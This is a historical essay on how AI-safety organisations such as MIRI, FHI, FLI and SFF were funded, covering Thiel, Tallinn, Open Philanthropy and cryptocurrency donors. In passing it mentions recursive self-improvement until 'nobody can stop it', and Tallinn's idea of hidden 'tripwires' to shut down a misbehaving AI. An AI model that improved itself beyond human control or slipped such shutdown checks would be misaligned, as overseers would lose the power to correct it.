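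Whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere is harder to judge. In 2010 few investors were interested in AI, which had disappointed people for half a century. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the company was "clearly contrarian". By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Investors attracted by a subject's unpopularity are rare, and Hassabis would hardly have spent a year pursuing Thiel if he had had easy alternatives nearer home.

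However, other investors supplied the remaining £600,000, and Hassabis already had a track record. He had worked on *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold 15 million copies, run his own games studio for seven years, and published influential research on memory. He also had a business plan, in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research. By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy the company. Around the same time, Google paid $44 million to hire the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students.

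So the difficult period lasted only about two years. But the later offers are not fully independent evidence that DeepMind could have managed without Thiel, because Google became interested after the company demonstrated a system it had built in the meantime, which taught itself to play Atari games. Elon Musk, another early investor, met Hassabis at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Without Thiel, Hassabis would probably still have raised some money, but less or later. The investment is therefore better evidence that Thiel influenced when DeepMind started, and on what scale, than that he influenced whether its founders worked on AI at all.

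Yudkowsky's part in this is odd given what his institute believed. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell that they were wary of producing patents or commercial products, because spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could "work directly against our mission". Six months earlier Yudkowsky, their best-known researcher, had found an investor for a company whose goal was to build general AI. Neither *Times* article explains why he did it.

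DeepMind's founders believed that they could protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman said that the aim was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to stop it. Yudkowsky may have thought in 2010 that cautious people would do less harm building the technology than whoever would build it otherwise. He no longer thinks so, and says in the profile that every company trying to build such systems "should be shut down".

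### Other people who may have met there

The DeepMind case is unusual because the people involved have described what happened. For most other encounters linked to the Summit, the evidence is a programme or an announcement.

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), published six weeks before that year's Summit, Karnofsky announced that he would attend. He wrote that he knew the institute's work only from two blogs, LessWrong and *Overcoming Bias*, and from talking to Vassar, its president. The announcement shows only that he planned to go. If he did go, he didn't learn there that Jaan Tallinn supported the institute, because he said he hadn't known when the staff named Tallinn as a supporter the following February. The two men began corresponding that May.

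Tallinn and Tegmark both spoke at the 2011 Summit in New York, where Tegmark's talk was called "The future of life: a cosmic perspective". The two men later helped to found the Future of Life Institute, but their appearance at the same Summit doesn't show that their partnership began there. There were more than twenty speakers over two days, so they may have barely met, or they may already have been friends. Tallinn had already taken up the cause by then, having offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute in December 2010, ten months before he spoke.

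The 2012 programme lists Chris Olah, later of Anthropic, in a session for Thiel Fellows with Laura Deming and others. He was still very young, and the other speakers at the Singularity Institute event included Tallinn, Muehlhauser, Hanson and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. The listing doesn't show that Olah talked to any of them, and he was there because of Thiel's fellowship, not any work on AI safety.

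Armstrong's talk in 2012 is much better evidence of a working relationship, although the people involved are less well known. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong, at Oxford, analysed them with Sotala and reported that people tended to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. MIRI later added a warning that an error in the dataset had affected the findings. The two institutes had been working together before Armstrong presented the result at the conference.

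The institute also drew people from LessWrong and local groups. According to Timelines, the institute described LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. Muehlhauser thought Vassar's most important achievement might be the local groups he had built, first in New York from 2006 and then in the Bay Area. The New York group produced three members of staff, including Willey, who organised the last three Summits. The groups met every week, which gave their members far more chance to influence one another than the Summit did in one weekend a year.

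### The sale and the new name

Singularity University approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011. It taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies from a campus at a NASA research park in California. The buyer's co-founder and chancellor was Kurzweil, one of the Summit's original backers.

The two sides announced the deal on 6 December 2012. Singularity University bought the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. It planned to expand the programme to match its own courses, which covered energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design as well as AI. The announcement gave no price. Muehlhauser later called the proceeds "a sizable chunk of funding" and compared the sale to a successful exit, when a start-up's founders sell their company.

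Most of the money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). That fund could not pay for daily operations, so the institute ran its usual winter appeal at the same time. Eight donors offered to match gifts up to $115,000. They included longtime supporters Edwin Evans and Robert Zahra, and Mihály Barasz, a mathematician at Google.

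Barasz had also spent a week in November at the institute's Berkeley office, working on the mathematics of Friendly AI with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Marcello Herreshoff. The institute thought their result was worth one to three papers. It now wanted to pay for this kind of work. Muehlhauser summed up the change as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the institute had concentrated largely on building a movement for twelve years, and that the movement was now big enough to supply researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them.

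One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute. The 2012 programme partly supports his view, since few of the talks were about making AI safe. But Hassabis had met Thiel through the Summit, and by selling it the institute gave up its main way of bringing researchers and investors together in person.

The institute was supposed to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years, but Singularity University did not continue it in its old form. Willey left when the sale went through and later organised some of the EA Global conferences for the effective altruism movement. Timelines suggests that these conferences inherited some of the Summit's character. The two shared an organiser, but EA Global served a movement with its own members and aims.

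The institute also had to find a new name, since the sale was partly meant to end the confusion between two organisations called "Singularity". On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its market research on the choice, researchers had said that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that they preferred a general name, like those of university departments. The old name had helped when the institute was looking for supporters among transhumanists, who already knew what the singularity was, but it now hoped to hire mathematicians and computer scientists.

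For a few months singularity.org sent visitors on to MIRI's new website. By August 2013 the address led to Singularity University.

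## Jaan Tallinn and the institutes he funded

Jaan Tallinn spoke at the last two Singularity Summits, but he has no known tie to the Extropians and became interested in AI risk by reading about it. He ran a computer games company in Estonia in the 1990s, when the Extropians were arguing about superintelligence. He later helped build Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and Skype, the internet calling service that made him rich.

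### From reader to donor

Tallinn described how he first contacted Yudkowsky in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. In 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype and wondering what to do next, he came across Yudkowsky's essays on *Overcoming Bias*. The roughly one thousand essays were mixed in with Hanson's posts and long comment threads. Tallinn wrote software that sorted the essays by date, marked which links were worth clicking, and cut off each thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. He eventually decided that Yudkowsky could write faster than he himself could read, and emailed him.

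They met in March 2009 at a restaurant at San Francisco airport and talked for four hours, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Semafor says Tallinn was a sceptic until that conversation, but the essays had probably done much to persuade him already. He had been interested enough to write software to read them, and in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* he said the argument that persuaded him most was one he had read on the blog. It was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and repeats the process until nobody can stop it.

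Tallinn's link to the 1990s list is therefore indirect. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both subscribed to it, and their blog belonged to the institute that Bostrom, another subscriber, had founded. Tallinn did not need to know this history to find the essays convincing.

His choice of partners owed more to the network. In the comments under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025), he explained why a European gave so much of his money in the United States. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, apart from some people at FHI, "so this is where i found my collaborators". Anyone else who wanted to fund AI safety in 2009 would have had few other options.

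### The early gifts

In December 2010, Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute. This is the first of Tallinn's gifts with a known sum. In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell telephoned Tallinn to ask why he valued the institute. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said that he knew little of the institute's research and that its most important contribution, by far, had been to point out the problem. He wanted it to build practical tools, such as "tripwires" hidden from the AI that would shut it down if it misbehaved. He also said that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing.

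Tallinn argued for supporting it because of the stakes. He put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where even an unpromising search for a cure is better than doing nothing. Karnofsky replied that people who know too little about a bomb to help the bomb squad should put their energy into something else.

Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call, and he was even more doubtful. He thought the institute's idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was so vague that it might not apply to what actually happened, and that people's efforts to prevent a disaster might cause it. Ten years later Tallinn led the first big investment in Anthropic.

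MIRI lists Tallinn among the donors who have each given it at least $500,000. It separately lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit through which he also gave, at the same level, so his own entry may understate how much of his money reached MIRI. Fortune (2020) calls him a prominent donor to FHI, but the size of those gifts is unclear because FHI kept most of its private donors anonymous.

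By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. In that year's fireside chat, he said that if smart people who shared his aims wanted to work on existential risk, he gave them seed money, and if they stayed and became productive, he gave them more. This suited a field with few established institutions, because he could fund many small projects without first deciding which was best. It also favoured people he or his friends could already vouch for.

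### The Cambridge centre

Tallinn also lent the cause his reputation. He had found that people would take some arguments he believed were true seriously only if someone respected endorsed them, and that a successful programmer's endorsement was enough.

Tallinn's reputation helped persuade Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had shared a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011. According to Tallinn, Price wrote in *The New York Times* that he had heard the arguments about existential risk many times before, but began to take them seriously only when he met someone known for being practical about software who believed them. The arguments had not changed, so the Singularity Institute seems to have struggled to persuade academics like Price partly because of who was making them.

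In 2012 Tallinn, Price and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. None of the three came from the Extropians. Rees was an astronomer, a former president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords. He had reached the subject of existential risk by himself and published a book on threats to human survival in 2003. He also wrote the foreword to the volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited in 2008, so he knew of Bostrom's work before the centre existed. Tallinn admired how cleverly Rees balanced the "craziness" of the message against how listeners would perceive it.

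The centre's closest tie to the older circle was its first director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who came from Bostrom's staff at FHI. The founders had the kind of standing a university would recognise, and Tallinn provided early funding.

### The Future of Life Institute and Musk's gift

The Future of Life Institute followed near Boston in 2014. Its founders were Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark (Tegmark's wife), and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics. None of them is known to have been an Extropian. Tallinn and Tegmark were newcomers from the Singularity Institute's later years, when both spoke at the Singularity Summit.

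The new institute held its first large conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Four people from the old circle, Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, attended along with dozens of university and industry researchers, including DeepMind's three founders and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. The Singularity Summits had struggled to attract working computer scientists, but leading ones were now signing an open letter that called for research on keeping AI beneficial.

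Elon Musk was there too, and within days he announced he would give the institute $10 million for research, more than six times what Thiel reportedly gave the Singularity Institute in total. The institute passed on most of Musk's money. Its first round of grants that summer paid about $7 million to 37 projects, a figure that Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* also gives. FHI's researchers received roughly a quarter of the money, and most of the rest went to people at universities with no connection to transhumanism.

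Musk did not come from the Extropians either, but Fortune reports that Bostrom's views on superintelligent machines influenced him. He had praised *Superintelligence* and invested in DeepMind before he reached Puerto Rico, so he was already worried. The institute gave him research to fund by offering a list of questions that academics had agreed were respectable. Neither the Singularity Institute nor FHI could easily have arranged such a list by itself.

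### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

By 2018 Tallinn had decided to give faster. He thought the human economy would quite likely not survive the arrival of human-level AI, and he saw no point in still having a fortune when money became meaningless. He asked Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and was then at BERI, to help "institutionalize" him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew out of this and made its first grants in 2019. Critch was connected through MIRI and was too young to have been on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

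The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Tallinn appoints a group of "recommenders" rather than choosing the grants one by one. Each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The value usually falls as the grant grows, because a group's first salary tends to matter more than its tenth.

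For example, suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points a dollar and anything beyond that at 4. She values the first $200,000 for group B at 6 points a dollar and anything beyond that at 2. The program gives each next dollar to the group for which she values it more. With $250,000 to distribute, it would give A the first $100,000 and B the remaining $150,000. With $400,000, it would give A $100,000, then B $200,000, then A the last $100,000.

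Tallinn likewise sets a function for how much he wants to defer to each recommender, and the program simulates many ways of dividing his money between them. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round. The program also averages all their functions to create an imaginary extra member, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender". At the end, Tallinn can make some adjustments.

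One or two enthusiasts can fund an application even if everybody else gives it nothing. This avoids the kind of cautious committee that Yudkowsky complained about in 2002.

His old institute, MIRI, has benefited from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks for "freedom" and "fairness". It recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest sum in the round. Only $46,000 of this came from the main track, and the rest came from the freedom track. Two of the main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, which looks like a conflict of interest. Most of the award, $1,392,000, was a promise to match other people's gifts, so MIRI had to raise money elsewhere before it could collect that part.

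The fund introduced these matching pledges in 2025, partly to make its grantees less dependent on it. Tallinn had already said in 2018 that he could not easily give BERI more because his share of its income would become too large.

The round's recommendations came to $34.33 million, above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had predicted. The fund expected to pay out $34.92 million because some early grants had exceeded the final recommendations. The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the $14.97 million directed by the six on the main track. The fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Tallinn had left the evaluation of individual groups to the recommenders, but he still decided how much weight each recommender had.

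*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis, classified 86% of the money for the 89 recommended organisations as AI funding and 7% as biology funding. The largest grant was $2,035,000 to the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. The table shows the recipients that descend most directly from the older circle.

| Recipient in 2025 | Recommended | Connection |
|---|---|---|
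| MIRI | $1,607,000 | Founded by Yudkowsky and the Atkinses |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | Runs LessWrong |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | Began as a team at FHI |
| Foresight Institute | $175,000 | Shared members with the Extropians |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $60,000 | Bostrom's organisation since FHI closed |

Together they received $3.9 million, about 11% of the round. Most of the money went to newer groups, but some of the recommenders who judged them had been involved for years, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nathan Labenz, who had opened the 2012 Singularity Summit.

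The fund organised about $152 million in grants between 2019 and 2025, according to its own count, reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The annual total rose from $2 million in the first year to a peak of $41 million in 2024. Some of this money came from other donors, and Tallinn also gives outside the fund. *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* committed him in 2020 to five years of giving and tied the amount to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he owed $42 million, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100), and he reported grants of $51 million.

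The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026, and planned to announce the results throughout the autumn. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives the main track a budget of $10 million to $20 million. Separate rounds cover particular themes, including "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", a subject familiar to the Extropians. Dustin Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a funder. The fund lists $112,000 and $239,000 from the two of them for AI Impacts, the forecasting project that FHI alumni began, and $1,305,000 from Tallinn alone for the AI Futures Project.

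### Investing in the companies he feared

Tallinn has also invested in firms that build AI. Semafor reported in 2023 that he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. Labenz counts nearly 180 in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, about half a dozen of them doing fundamental AI research.

Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have been worth some $6 million at the $600 million Google reportedly paid. Writers often name him beside Thiel as one of the original backers, but Tallinn has said that his fund took no part in the first round. He also served on the board, which gave him better access than the size of his stake suggests.

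Fortune calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor, which interviewed him, says he put no money in, though he offered to pay for the company's safety research. Semafor's version is more specific and probably right.

Tallinn committed much more to Anthropic. When he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he got in touch immediately, and in 2021 he led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Three years earlier he had said that he supported nonprofits almost exclusively, because anyone who aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. He had also said that the usual pitch from such companies, to do fundamental AI research and then profit from it, "almost never works".

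Tallinn turned down a seat on the board. He explained on Hsu's podcast that it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Though he had never been an Extropian himself, he argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute, which three Extropians had founded, and then moved to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and so became a director of one of the leading AI companies.

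Tallinn's simplest reason for investing is "to displace money that doesn't care". He has since added that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had not. He also has more to give away when his investments do well, and he believes his giving matters most if AI advances quickly.

Critics reply that if Tallinn fears AI, he shouldn't help to build it. He thinks they exaggerate how much his money speeds up AI, but he concedes that the criticism is fair if one judges the policy that people like him follow, rather than his act alone. If every worried investor reasons that somebody else will invest anyway, they all invest. Tallinn also accepts that it is plausible that money from someone well known for worrying about AI reassured engineers who were deciding whether to join. He discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Soares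 at the time, and hesitated because it might signal approval.

Wei Dai, the cryptographer from the Extropians list, had the same opportunity to invest in Anthropic and declined. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, become biased in its favour, or take part in something he thought made existential risk worse. He says he doesn't regret this, even though the stake would have grown several hundredfold, partly because he can't find enough recipients for the money whom he trusts not to do more harm than good. Tallinn also worries that good intentions can backfire, but he decided to invest.

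His case is weakest on timing. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he admits that investing first and giving later doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. But he also says his giving is most needed if progress is rapid.

Tallinn was already disappointed in 2023, when Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such work. He had been ambivalent from the start, because a careful new company was also one more competitor in the race.

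By April 2026 he was slightly more hopeful. Anthropic had held back the release of its Mythos model, and he told Hsu that this was the first serious counterexample to his view that the companies would never restrain themselves. He took no credit for it, because each investor had less and less say as Anthropic grew. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do, and his own efforts have moved to politics. He first talked to legislators, but that achieved little with the current US administration, so he is now trying to build public demand for rules.

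## Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency donors

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who had argued with Tallinn about the Singularity Institute in 2011, later ran Open Philanthropy and directed far more money than Tallinn did. He first published an opinion of the institute on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, because several readers had asked for one. He believed AI carried enormous risks as well as benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute offered donors a strong opportunity to do good.

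One reader suggested that a charity with even a modest effect on the risk of extinction would do more good than any charity that helps people now. Karnofsky thought many supporters moved too quickly from this idea to donating. He compared their reasoning to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no evidence describes stakes so vast that the arithmetic seems to require paying him. Karnofsky said he would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he had no such numbers for the institute.

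Nick Beckstead, a young philosopher who would work for Karnofsky a few years later, challenged him on this. Beckstead pointed out that a voter in some American swing states has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. He also argued that people who can't estimate a probability may still be confident that it is above some floor, such as one in a million. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any floor.

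### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky set out his reasons at length on LessWrong in May 2012. He began by arguing that switching on an AI the institute had designed to have friendly goals would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the design and found nothing wrong. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, the cryptographer from the Extropians list, who had pointed out that proofs of security in cryptography still turn out to be wrong after decades of practice.

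Karnofsky preferred "tool" AI, which would show its user a plan that the user could ignore, as Google Maps does with a route. An "agent" would carry out the plan itself. He believed that programmers could build even a very intelligent system as a tool, since nearly all existing software worked that way. He also believed that the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to think about agents, and he thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would eventually seem meaningless or unimportant.

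Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. It published little for its size, and its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational without having matching achievements. The 2009 theft had cost it about 22% of that year's budget. Supporters had cited Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive endorsers, but after watching both men speak at Singularity Summits, Karnofsky doubted that either agreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to him to want faster innovation in general. Thiel's later complaints about the institute support that impression.

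Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a separate fund and wait for a better option. But he also called reducing existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and GiveWell planned to investigate it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, read a draft of the essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and agreed that its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In the comments under the essay, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

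Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. By his account, the poorly managed institute lasted long enough to find Muehlhauser, who could manage it, only because its donors, who included Thiel and the other early patrons, kept giving money.

Muehlhauser's formal answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, defended the years spent on conferences and blogging. It argued that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough capable people who cared about the problem, and that the institute had lacked both. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the board had expected to lose donors by reporting the theft. The board went ahead anyway, partly because he had read that embezzlers typically pass through many charities before one prosecutes.

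Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools separately. He argued that if people follow a machine's plans without fully understanding them, a bad plan can do as much harm as a bad action, so somebody still has to specify correctly what makes a plan good. A systems administrator made the more practical objection that once a program reliably gives the right answers, the natural next step is to let it act on them to save people the trouble. AI companies have since let their programs act on their own answers.

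### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky kept talking to the people he had criticised. In October 2013 he questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about their plans. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's plan to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, possibly posting the first draft on Facebook. The three met again the following January. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in "global catastrophic risks", a wider category than existential risks because it includes disasters humanity would survive.

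By September 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he explained that he had once supposed experts had strong reasons not to worry, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents. He gave up this view as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico. He wrote on the Open Philanthropy blog that he had previously seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, but now believed they had noticed an important issue early.

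The older network influenced Karnofsky, but largely through other people's reactions to it. By 2012 he had read most of Yudkowsky's essays and enjoyed them, but remained unconvinced.

### Five grants to MIRI

Even after Karnofsky came to regard AI risk as an outstanding cause, he had doubts about MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked the institute for its best recent work and received five results, most of them on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared most of the reviewing with seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Then the staff and advisers met for a whole day to compare impressions.

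Most of them were not impressed. Open Philanthropy estimated that the five results together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody built very powerful AI within 20 years using deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks. AI has since developed that way. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it was making progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers.

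If its review had been favourable, Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations". It thought its judgement might be wrong, since hardly anyone was qualified to assess the research, and it wanted more people working on the problem in different ways. It also wanted to repay MIRI for the staff time the review had taken.

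Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should get some money in recognition of this. The 2016 grant therefore partly rewarded work that two Extropians had funded, since Brian and Sabine Atkins were supporting Yudkowsky when he published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

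In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, with Beckstead as the investigator. This came to $1.25 million a year, about 52 times Yudkowsky's first fellowship, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main new evidence in MIRI's favour was a very positive review of one of its results by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The advisers were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

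In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it saw much the same advantages and disadvantages as before, but a committee on support for effective altruism now set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The largest grant, $7,703,750, followed in 2020. With another $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, the total had reached $14,756,250 by mid-2022. That is about nine times what Thiel reportedly gave, even though Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers had mostly doubted the research.

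### The people who moved

Several of the people making these decisions had already worked with the institutes they were judging. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute and a researcher at FHI. Christiano had attended MIRI's workshops, and Open Philanthropy concentrated on newer papers partly to avoid asking him to review his own work. By 2012 Beckstead had helped Muehlhauser outline a paper on AI risk, and he then held a research post at FHI. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to join Open Philanthropy, three years after answering Karnofsky's critique.

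These ties probably got MIRI a more patient hearing than strangers would have received. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But MIRI still didn't get the $3 million it might have received in 2016. The influence also ran the other way, since Karnofsky's criticism had helped push MIRI to publish more research and clearer arguments.

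Some of the same people later had roles at Anthropic. Amodei and Olah were among its founders, Muehlhauser joined the board, and Karnofsky took a job there after leaving Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. None of them is known to have belonged to the Extropians.

### How much went to the older institutes

Open Philanthropy made one of its first AI grants in August 2015, giving $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of everything it gave, based on an outside analysis on LessWrong.

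MIRI and FHI are the two large recipients that Extropians founded. MIRI received $14.3 million from 2017 onwards, and FHI received the £14.9 million, then worth roughly $20 million. Together they received about a tenth of the $336 million. That fraction is probably too high, because FHI spent some of its money on subjects other than AI, but it would be larger if it included groups that grew out of the two institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

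Most of the other nine-tenths therefore went to universities and newer organisations, although the analysis doesn't separate the two. Some single grants were larger than anything the older institutes received. In 2019 Georgetown University got $55 million to set up a centre on security and new technology, more than MIRI and FHI combined. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, got $30 million in 2017. More recently, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research received $36 million, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

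Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since greatly increased its funding. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about 24 times what it had given MIRI in total. The 2024 figure is half of the $336 million that the LessWrong analysis found for eight years, so the analysis must have used a narrower definition or incomplete data. A wider count would make the older institutes' share even smaller.

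Other funders have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, gives rough estimates, which may count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
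| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Tallinn's fund gave about 9% as much as Open Philanthropy in 2025, and on these estimates would give 3% as much in 2026. A donor of his size could once fund much of the field, but is now a fairly minor source of its money.

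When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" starting in 2015 (Coefficient Giving 2025). The claim is fair in the sense that it paid most of the field's salaries. But MIRI had been writing about the problem for 14 years by 2015, as Open Philanthropy said when it explained its first grant to MIRI.

### Cryptocurrency

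Cryptocurrency money reached MIRI separately. Of the 12 donors that MIRI listed in 2026 as having given at least $500,000, five made their names or money in cryptocurrency. Three are anonymous investors in Ethereum. One gave in 2017, another in 2018 and 2021, and the third in 2026. The other two are Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currencies.

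MIRI seems to order its list by the total each donor has given, though it doesn't explain the order. Tallinn was below the Thiel Foundation in an earlier version from late 2024, and by 2026 he had moved above it, after a round in which his fund recommended a large grant. If so, the anonymous investor at the top is MIRI's largest supporter and has given more than Open Philanthropy's $14.8 million, and the new donor of 2026 has already given more than Tallinn.

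People from the Extropians list did a good deal of the early work behind cryptocurrency. Wei Dai proposed a digital currency called b-money in 1998, and Nick Szabo designed a similar one, bit gold. Hal Finney built a system of reusable digital tokens in 2004, and in January 2009 he received the first bitcoin payment, sent by the currency's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Ethereum's designers later named small units of their currency the wei, the szabo and the finney.

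Nothing on record suggests that the Extropians helped to invent cryptocurrency and that its investors then funded the Extropians' institute out of loyalty. The names of Ethereum's units show that its designers admired the three men's work, but not that the designers knew them or shared their interest in AI. None of the three appears among MIRI's largest named donors. Buterin was two years old when the list's public archive began, and his documented tie to the network is the Thiel Fellowship. McCaleb has no known connection to the list.

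LessWrong is a more likely meeting place. Wei Dai was writing there about AI safety by 2012, and the site attracted programmers who were willing to take odd ideas seriously, including buying digital coins when they were nearly worthless. Some of them may have become rich and given money to a cause they already believed in. Effective altruism could have brought in others. But MIRI does not say how any of the five found it, and since three are anonymous, one of them could even be an old Extropian. The dates of the donations are easier to explain, because ether's price rose to new records in 2017, early 2018 and 2021, and its early buyers suddenly had far more to give.

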